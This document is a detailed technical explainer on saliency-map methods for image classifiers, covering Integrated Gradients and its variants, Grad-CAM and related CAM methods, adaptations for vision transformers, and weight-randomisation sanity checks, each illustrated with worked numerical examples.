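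The killer whale's black parts can now get nonzero scores, since most training images are not black in those places. For a linear model, however, each pixel's score is *w*ᵢ times the difference between *x*ᵢ and the average of *x*′ᵢ, so a pixel of exactly average colour scores zero, as a black pixel did before. In a deep network the gradient varies with the baseline, so the terms are unlikely to cancel exactly, but the choice of *D* still affects every score.

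### Where the speckle comes from

Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the network's output along the path from a black baseline and found that it rose quickly and then levelled off, so most of the total score came from small values of α. Those images are nearly black and unlike ordinary photographs, so training does little to make the network's gradients orderly there.

Gradients can also be erratic in deep networks generally. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from each value to the next, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

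The ReLUs explain this, because a route through the network contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the ReLUs in a layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both inputs of a pair. A ReLU that is active for one input is therefore active for the other with probability 1/2, and a route through *L* layers that is active for one input is active for the other with probability 1/2*ᴸ*. They prove that the correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 after ten layers. In residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers, the correlation falls much more slowly, as 1/√*L*, if the activations are also rescaled.

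These results are for networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. But Smilkov and colleagues found sharp fluctuations in a trained network's gradients. They gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph, and the gradient's red, green and blue values at one pixel changed substantially, though the network classified every image correctly.

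The theory concerns the gradient at two different inputs, so it only indirectly explains why two neighbouring pixels in the same image get unrelated scores. Neighbouring pixels reach the deeper layers through different weights, so when a ReLU switches on or off, their gradients can jump by different amounts.

Shattering alone can't explain a speckled Integrated Gradients map, because averaging over 200 steps would shrink independent errors by a factor of about 14. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) found that gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so the scores of the same irrelevant pixels can build up over many steps. In one of the paper's examples, the output hardly changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, but the gradients stayed large. This is possible only if some pixels push the output up about as much as others push it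 down. These contributions cancel in the total, so the completeness check doesn't detect them, but they remain in the map.

Some speckle may accurately reflect the model. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in the training photographs. The models 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ and 10*x*₁ − 9*x*₂ then give identical outputs on all of them. With a black baseline and both pixels at 1, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for the first model, and 10 and −9 for the second. The second pair of scores looks like noise, but it correctly describes a model whose output would change sharply if the pixels differed. Smilkov and colleagues also acknowledge that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision.

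A cleaner map is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Integrated Gradients is still the most widely used path method, according to Sarpong and Commey, despite years of attempts to fix it.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map, repeats this *n* times and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σₖ *M*(*x* + εₖ), for *k* = 1, …, *n*

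*M* is the map from any gradient method, including Integrated Gradients, and each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They inspected 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, but they had no measure of whether the maps were correct.

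When *M* is the plain gradient, SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. With enough samples, this gives an accurate gradient map of the network's average output over those copies, which is a different function from the network itself. The map is useful for learning how the network behaves around the photograph, but misleading about its response to the exact image. SmoothGrad removes only speckle that varies with the noise, so it leaves the scores at 10 and −9 in the two-pixel model, where the gradient is the same everywhere.

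One drawback of the noise is that it can push a nearly black pixel below zero, a value no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) measures the noise that such samples add by the probability that they leave the valid range, which was as high as 12.6 per cent in a simple experiment.

Schut and colleagues ran deletion tests on three networks, a small one for pictures of clothes and two for ImageNet. Lower scores are better:

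| Method | Clothing network | ResNet50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, as published | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, library version | 0.207 | 0.044 | 0.106 |

SmoothGrad improved Integrated Gradients on all three, so it probably does more than make the maps look cleaner. But it doesn't help on every kind of image. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared maps with regions that people had marked, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SmoothGrad raised Integrated Gradients from 0.655 to 0.773 on one ImageNet network but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.637 on photographs of the retina. They suspect that sparser maps work better on retinal images. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, scored 0.643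 on the same photographs.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Guided Integrated Gradients changes the path instead of averaging over noise. At each step, the program computes the gradient at the current image. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, it selects the 10 per cent with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign, and moves only those towards the photograph. Pixels with large gradients are left unchanged until their gradients shrink or no others are left. A pixel's score is the sum, over all steps, of its gradient times the distance it moves, so moving it while its gradient is small keeps its score small. The scores still add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, but the steps for one image have to run in sequence.

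This path can move far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues offer a version with anchors, points where the path must rejoin the line. Without anchors, the method raised the score against human markings from 0.655 to 0.712 on the same ImageNet network. On the retina photographs, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, below the edge detector's score, but with 20 anchors the score was 0.863.

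They also tested closed paths, which start at a photograph, pass through two random points and return to the photograph. They argue that every pixel's correct score is zero, because each route has a reverse that cancels it. The mean squared error of Guided Integrated Gradients was between a fifth and just over a quarter of the straight path's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test rewards small scores and the method is designed to produce them.

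The path can also turn a slight difference in gradient into a large difference in score. For the function *x*₁ · *x*₂, the gradient for each input is the current value of the other. If the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0.1, 0.2), *x*₂ starts with the smaller gradient, so it moves all the way to 3 before *x*₁ moves. The scores are 2.7 for *x*₁ and 0.28 for *x*₂. With a baseline of (0.2, 0.1), *x*₁ moves first, and the scores become 0.08 and 2.9. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives 1.44 and 1.54 with the first baseline, and 1.24 and 1.74 with the second.

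In the deletion tests of Schut and colleagues, the published version did worse than Integrated Gradients on two of the three networks. The version in the developers' software library did modestly better than Integrated Gradients on all three. It limits the path differently and by default lets 25 per cent of the pixels change at a time. The method does produce cleaner maps, but whether they are more accurate seems to depend on the network and on details of the implementation.

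### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that the speckle arises because fine detail enters too early. On the straight path from baseline to image, the cat's outline and the grain of its fur brighten at the same rate. Their method brings in the broad structure before the fine detail.

For each colour, the difference between the photograph and the baseline is a grid of numbers. Singular value decomposition writes this grid as a sum of simple patterns, σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ, each of them a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The singular value σᵢ gives the pattern's strength. In natural photographs, the strongest patterns usually hold large shapes and areas of contrast, and the weakest hold texture and noise. The spectral path is

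γ(α) = *x*′ + Σᵢ φᵢ(α) σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

where φᵢ rises steadily from 0 to 1, starting at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁) and taking a further ω to finish. Kim and colleagues set ω to 0.4. The strongest pattern then enters between α = 0 and α = 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the very weakest between 0.6 and 1. Setting ω to 1 restores the straight line.

They score maps by how much the class probability differs between adding the top pixels first and removing them first. For three networks on ImageNet, the spectral path raised this score from 0.159 to 0.342, from 0.240 to 0.374 and from 0.192 to 0.378. It also beat the straight path when they retrained a network on images without the top-scoring pixels. It took about 16 per cent longer than Integrated Gradients.

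Much of this gain may come from avoiding the black baseline's worst effects. In a check on 500 images, replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image raised ordinary Integrated Gradients' score from 0.156 to 0.304. The spectral method scored 0.314 with the same baseline, so its large lead shrank to 0.010.

The mathematics is no reason to prefer the spectral path as an explanation either. For any number *k*, the strongest *k* patterns give the closest copy of the difference between the photograph and the baseline that any *k* such patterns can give. Kim and colleagues stress that this justifies how they build the path but does not show that the scores are faithful. The decomposition uses only the photograph and the baseline, so the path would be the same for a trained network and one with random weights. If the output levels off once the broad shapes are in place, texture added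 later gets little credit, even if it would have been enough by itself. On text, where strong patterns need not carry broad meaning, a strict strongest-first order did worse than Integrated Gradients in three of four tests.

### Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight path but average over baselines that lie on it. A baseline at position *s* collects gradients only from *s* to 1. Gradients near the photograph therefore count for almost every baseline, and gradients near the original baseline for very few. If all positions are equally likely, the average is

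PS-IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

The only change from Integrated Gradients is the extra α, so the method takes no more computation. Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradient contains independent noise at every step, the variance of each score falls to a third. They confirmed this by adding artificial noise to three functions of three variables, but did not test an image classifier.

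The extra factor of α shrinks the signal as well as the noise. If the true gradient is constant, the score halves, but the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 per cent of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15 per cent relative to the score. The picture would look no cleaner, because saliency maps usually scale brightness to the highest scores.

The scores shrink more when the output levels off early. For the one-ReLU network of the previous section, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the score drops from 1 to 0.25. The scores add up to the output at the photograph minus the average output along the path, and this difference is close to zero if the network recognises the cat in a very dim image. The method gives less weight to the part of the path where most of the Integrated Gradients score comes from.

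*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces each image on the path with a distribution. It tracks the network's average response as information about each feature increases, so a score no longer depends on the gradient at any single dimmed image.

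## How does Grad-CAM compute its heat map, and why is the map coarse?

Grad-CAM avoids the speckle of pixel-level methods because it doesn't compute gradients for individual pixels. Backpropagation stops at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, where a grid of 14 × 14 positions or fewer represents a photograph 224 pixels wide. Grad-CAM scores those positions and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the photograph. It uses no baseline or path, so it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

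Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Late layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, than early layers do. But many networks follow their convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no grid to draw a map on because every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

### The algorithm

Let *A*ᵏ be the *k*-th feature map of the chosen layer, *A*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ* its activation at row *i* and column *j*, *Z* the number of positions in each map, and *y* the class score before softmax. In VGG-16, a network that Selvaraju and colleagues used in their experiments, the chosen layer has 512 feature maps, each with 14 × 14 positions.

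The program first runs the photograph through the network and stores the feature maps. It then runs backpropagation from the class score to this layer, which gives one gradient for every activation. Next, it averages the gradients over all the positions of each feature map, so that each channel gets a single weight:

α*ₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ*ᵢⱼ* ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ*

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried taking the largest gradient in each channel, but the average worked better. Finally, the program multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results position by position, and replaces negative sums with zero:

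*L* = ReLU(Σ*ₖ* α*ₖ* *A*ᵏ)

Suppose a toy network has a grid of four positions, with the cat on the left and the dog on the right. One channel responds to stripes and another to a dog's muzzle. For "tiger cat", the stripe channel has a weight of 0.4 and the muzzle channel has a weight of −0.3. For "boxer", the weights are −0.2 and 0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
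| Stripe channel | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Muzzle channel | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum for "tiger cat" | 2 | −1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Map for "tiger cat" | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum for "boxer" | −1 | 3 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Map for "boxer" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The activations are the same for both classes, so the heat moves from one animal to the other only because the weights differ.

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the final ReLU so that the map shows only evidence for the class. They expect negative positions to belong to other classes, and found that maps without the ReLU sometimes spread beyond the object. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions that lower the class's score. In the toy network, the reversed map for "tiger cat" is (0, 1.8, 0, 0.6), which covers the dog.

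To draw the heat map, software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes the hottest position equally bright in every map, so a map for a class with hardly any support can look as intense as one for the class the network predicts with high confidence.

Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, so the score *y* need not belong to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to words in a caption and to answers to questions about a picture.

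### The link to CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, or CAM, which Bolei Zhou and colleagues published in 2016. CAM works only for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolution, a step called global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and one fully connected layer turns the averages into class scores. If *w*ₖ is the weight from channel *k* to the class, the score is

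*y* = Σ*ₖ* *w*ₖ × (1/*Z*) Σ*ᵢⱼ* *A*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ*ᵢⱼ* (Σ*ₖ* *w*ₖ *A*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ*)

apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the photograph. The second form adds up the same numbers in a different order, and in doing so it divides the score among the positions. The sum in brackets is CAM's value for one position.

In such a network, the gradient for every activation in channel *k* is *w*ₖ/*Z*, so their average, α*ₖ*, is also *w*ₖ/*Z*. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore CAM's map divided by *Z*, and rescaling removes that factor. Before the ReLU, the values add up to the class score, again apart from the constant. This is completeness with a baseline of all-zero activations, but the ReLU breaks it by setting negative values to zero.

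VGG-16 has several fully connected layers and no global average pooling. To use CAM on it, a developer has to replace those layers and retrain the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised the error rate for the network's first guess on ImageNet from 30.4 to 33.4 per cent. Grad-CAM works on the unmodified network, but there its gradients can differ from one position to another, and averaging them discards those differences.

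### How coarse the map is

On an image 224 pixels wide, a 14 × 14 grid has cells 16 pixels wide. ResNet-50, another common classifier, ends in a 7 × 7 grid, so its cells are 32 pixels wide. Its map has 49 values to cover 50,176 pixels, and the cat's eye and ear may well fall in the same cell.

Enlarging the map hides its coarse grid. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, fills each pixel with a weighted average of the nearest cells. Between neighbouring cells with values of 8 and 2, it gives 6.5, 5 and 3.5 at equal intervals. Only the 8 and the 2 come from the network, but the smooth slope may lead a viewer to think that the evidence fades gradually between them.

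Each cell also depends on far more of the photograph than it covers. A 3 × 3 convolution extends the area a cell depends on by one grid step on every side, and each pooling layer doubles the length of later grid steps. VGG-16's last feature maps come after 13 convolutions and four pooling layers, so a cell 16 pixels wide depends on a square 196 pixels wide, which is most of the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to read a cell as a description of the pixels beneath it, but defends the practice on the ground that convolutional networks keep information roughly in place.

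Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps became steadily worse at earlier layers, where the units cover smaller areas of the image and respond to simpler local patterns.

### Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the missing detail by combining Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a method introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains this variant of the gradient map as a combination of two rules. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at ReLUs whose input was negative, and the "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative. Guided Backpropagation blocks it in both cases:

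| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the way forward | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Gradient from the layer above | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Passed on by backpropagation | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed on by the deconvnet | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Passed on by Guided Backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures are cleaner than those of either parent method, but the numbers in them are no longer the gradient of the class score.

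Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. If the edge of a stripe has a value of 0.5 in the Guided Backpropagation map, and the Grad-CAM value there is 0.9 for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for "boxer", the products are 0.45 and 0.05. The resulting map has fine detail and covers only one animal.

However, the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely differ between the classes. Almost all the difference between the two combined pictures comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, so the sharp stripes are weak evidence that stripes raised the score for "tiger cat".

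### When averaging moves the heat

Suppose a channel has activations (4, 0, 0, 2) over four positions, and the class score is 4 times the last activation, or 8. The gradients are (0, 0, 0, 4), which average to 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by 1 and displays (4, 0, 0, 2), so its map is brightest at the first position, which has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the error to the single weight per channel. Whatever the gradients are, each channel enters the Grad-CAM map as a scaled copy of itself, either upright or with all its signs reversed. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the average and multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

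*H* = Σ*ₖ* (∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ) ⊙ *A*ᵏ

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication position by position. In the example, HiResCAM correctly gives (0, 0, 0, 8). The formula is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels.

Averaging can also cancel a channel out. If a channel has activations (5, 1) and gradients (3, −3) at two positions, those positions contribute 15 and −3 to the score. But the gradients average to zero, so the channel adds nothing to the Grad-CAM map at either position.

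How much this matters depends on how the network ends:

| End of the network | Examples | Grad-CAM at the last convolution | HiResCAM at the last convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Exact | Exact, and the same map |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 | Can misplace heat | Exact |
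| Several fully connected layers | VGG-16, AlexNet | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"Exact" here means that each cell's value, before any ReLU, is its true share of the class score. In the second row, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, and HiResCAM displays the terms of that sum. In the third row, the score is no longer a weighted sum, and gradient times input has the same trouble with saturation as it does at the pixels.

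HiResCAM therefore gives the same map as Grad-CAM for the many classifiers that end like ResNet. To get different maps, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step. They used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection of 20 kinds of object. In the modified ResNet, the average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class because its formula is the definition of the true contributions, so the experiment measures how far the two methods diverge but does not independently test HiResCAM.

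Draelos and Carin also paid 42 online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps. For 16 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger; for dogs, the split was 71 to 14 per cent. They also usually found it more focused on the named object. A developer who chooses a method by looking at its maps may therefore prefer the less accurate one. In chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

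### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the same fault on a network that could not use the bottom of any photograph. They took a version of VGG-16 with a final grid of 14 × 14 and permanently set to zero every weight connecting the lowest nine rows of the grid to the rest of the network. After training on ImageNet, the network was still a reasonable classifier. Its first guess was right 66.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 per cent for the same network with those weights intact.

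The cells left after masking still depend on pixels well below the area they cover. The top five rows of cells cover 80 rows of pixels but depend on 170, so the mask cut off only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, from the output.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. They pasted together ImageNet photographs for the first set and used an image generator for the second. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of the squared values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. An evenly bright map would score 49 per cent. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 per cent on the first set and 21.6 per cent on the second, though the correct score was zero.

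HiResCAM did score zero, since the gradients at the masked cells are zero. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, even though the network could use more than half of that area. Correcting the averaging error therefore identifies the right cells, but those cells are still a poor guide to which pixels the network can use.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simple network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a mask over half the grid. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the masked half. With random weights, a cell's sum is as likely to be negative as positive, but the final ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which largely explains the positive average. The trained network is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, though it too was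 built so that positions mattered very unequally, whereas a network that ends in global average pooling gives every position the same weights.

### Variants

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 methods and gives their common form as a weighted sum of feature maps. Most of the methods differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they use and how they test the result.

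Grad-CAM++ addresses patterns that cover few cells. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) imagine a grid of 80 cells and three channels that detect parts of an object covering 15, 4 and 2 cells. Every activation is 1 where the part is present, and so is every gradient. Averaging gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part is 7.5 times as dim as the largest, although a cell of either part affects the score equally. The same thing can happen when a photograph contains several dogs of different sizes. Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with

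*w*ₖ = Σ*ᵢⱼ* *a*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ* × ReLU(∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ*)

The coefficients *a*ᵏ*ᵢⱼ* are meant to compensate for size. In the example, they are 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, which gives all three channels a weight of 1. In real networks, the method computes the coefficients from second and third derivatives.

*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) criticises that derivation and finds that Grad-CAM++ gives nearly the same maps as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging. If so, the compensation for size largely fails in practice. The example has no negative gradients, so removing them would leave the weights at 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Grad-CAM++ also kept a single weight per channel. In the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, it put more heat in the unusable strip than Grad-CAM did (28.8 per cent on the first set).

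Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight the channels without using gradients. Score-CAM multiplies the photograph by each enlarged feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score to set that channel's weight. Ablation-CAM removes each feature map in turn and measures how far the class score falls. Both need a run of the network for every channel, and both still give each channel a single weight. On the same pictures, Score-CAM scored 19.9 per cent and Ablation-CAM 21.0 per cent.

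LayerCAM gives each position its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but uses only positive gradients. For the channel with activations (5, 1) and gradients (3, −3), it displays 15 and 0. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how LayerCAM combines detail from early layers with meaning from late ones. Eshghi and colleagues warn that higher resolution can amplify noise if the map is only weakly tied to the class.

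*Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) combines Grad-CAM with the path from Integrated Gradients. The method brightens the image in steps from black, computes a map at each step and averages the maps. Each map uses the change in activations since the black image instead of the activations themselves. The researchers tested the maps by keeping only the top 15 per cent of pixels and measuring the average loss of confidence, where less is better. The loss fell from 49.5 per cent with Grad-CAM to 48.0 per cent on VGG-16, and from 35.8 to 34.5 per cent on ResNet-50. With 20 steps, an image took 54.8 milliseconds, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

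That is a small gain for nearly five times the computation. The method also lacks the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. At each step, it multiplies the gradient by the whole change in activation from the black image, whereas a path integral would use only the change during that step. If the activations grow in proportion to brightness, this introduces the same extra factor of α that halves a linear model's scores in Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients.

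### Comparing two classes

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes what the map explains instead of how it is weighted. The paper points out that a map for one class highlights everything that raises its score, including features that raise the scores of similar classes just as much. In its example, the blue body of a Blue Grosbeak also counts as evidence for the Grandala, another blue bird. The two species differ mainly in wing colour, but Grad-CAM highlights the body, and its maps for the two classes are almost identical.

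Finer-CAM takes the gradient of a difference between scores, *y*ᶜ − γ*y*ᵈ, where *c* is the class to explain and *d* a similar one. Gradients of differences are differences of gradients, so each channel's weight becomes

α*ₖ*ᶜ − γα*ₖ*ᵈ

Suppose a fur channel has a weight of 0.5 for both "tiger cat" and "tabby", and a stripe channel has a weight of 0.4 for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for "tabby". In the ordinary map for "tiger cat", fur counts more than stripes. With γ = 0.6, the value Zhang and colleagues use, the weights become 0.2 for fur and 0.34 for stripes, so stripes count more. By default, they average the weighted sums over the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. Subtracting two finished maps would give a different and noisier result, because each ReLU has already removed the negative values.

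To test Finer-CAM, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5 per cent of pixels and measured how much more confidence the network lost in the right class than in the most similar one. On a set of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. The test favours Finer-CAM because it measures the same contrast that Finer-CAM computes, and they acknowledge this for the version that compares the top two classes. On an ordinary deletion test, which measures only confidence in the right class, the scores were 0.079 and 0.076, a negligible difference.

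A map of what separates a tiger cat from a tabby is usefully clearer in meaning than a map of everything that supports "tiger cat". But each cell still adds up all the channels, so the map cannot show which property mattered.

### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which are not built around convolutional feature maps. A standard one, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch by a token, a list of 768 numbers. Attention layers pass information between all the tokens, including an extra class token that the model uses to make its prediction.

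To apply Grad-CAM, developers set the class token aside, arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, and treat each token's 768 numbers as channels. The formulas then work as before. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) does this with the output of the last linear layer in the last block. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses the normalisation step after the last block instead.

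In a standard vision transformer, the final classifier uses only the class token. After the last attention step, patch tokens can't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and a map computed there is blank. The developer therefore has to choose an earlier layer, take the channel weights from the class token's gradient, or use a network whose classifier also uses the patch tokens.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices involved in applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer. A program can take its "feature maps" from six places in each block, including the token values and the attention weights between tokens. It can average the gradients over the patch tokens or use those of the class token. Since ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, these choices give well over 100 possible maps for one photograph and one class. For a photograph that the network correctly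 labelled as a soft-coated wheaten terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the maps that highlighted the dog. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last.

A plausible-looking map is a poor reason to choose a layer, as the workers' preference for Grad-CAM over HiResCAM suggests. Wall and colleagues do not claim that any of the choices is correct. Distance on the grid also means less in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, because a patch token can contain information from the whole photograph after a single attention layer, while a VGG-16 cell depends only on a limited square around it.

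Few researchers report which map they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers from major computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal IEEE Access that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified their adaptation or said whose adaptation they had followed. In 135 of the papers, the maps served only as illustrations, but 23 used them as a component of a larger system, for example to propose the outline of an object. In such a system, an unreported choice of layer can change the output as well as the map.

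## Does the map follow what the model computes?

A network's saliency maps should change when, and only when, what it computes changes. But some common methods produce nearly the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, and some produce different maps for inputs that a network treats alike.

### Maps of a ruined network

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the layer that outputs the class scores down to the first convolution. After each stage, they computed new maps for the same photographs and compared them with the trained model's maps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

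In a second test, they shuffled the training labels of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), and trained networks on them until the networks gave the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Such a network has memorised its answers and does no better than guessing on new images. If its map for a handwritten 0 matches the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map can't show what connects the shape of a 0 with the label "0".

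| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs become unrelated | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still covers most of the digit |

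Guided Grad-CAM also failed the test of random weights. It takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so this is what one would expect.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the maps are compared using signed scores or absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when they used signed scores, but it stayed high when they used absolute values. In the absolute-value maps, a person could still make out the bird after several stages of randomization. Many saliency maps plot absolute values, so a developer could easily mistake a randomized network's map for a working network's.

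Grad-CAM did not pass clearly on every measure either. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of Guided Backpropagation.

### Why the outline survives

Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Randomising the weights changes the gradient but leaves the difference alone. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the baseline is black, and two random networks give them unrelated gradients:

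| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average gradient, network A | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Score, network A | 0.9 | −1.6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average gradient, network B | −1.5 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Score, network B | −1.35 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The first three scores change sign from one network to the other. But in both networks, the two bright pixels have the largest scores in absolute value and the black pixel scores zero, so both maps look like a noisy copy of the photograph.

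*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier version of the randomisation study, worked out how far this effect could explain the result on MNIST. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline they score zero whatever the network does. Shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute values. Two random maps that share zeros at half their pixels already correlate at more than 0.8.

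When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply after they randomised the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two random sets of gradients gave an average correlation of 0.42, so almost all the remaining similarity came from the digit. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero as the network lost its ability to recognise the digit, but viewers don't see this because display software rescales every map to the same brightness range.

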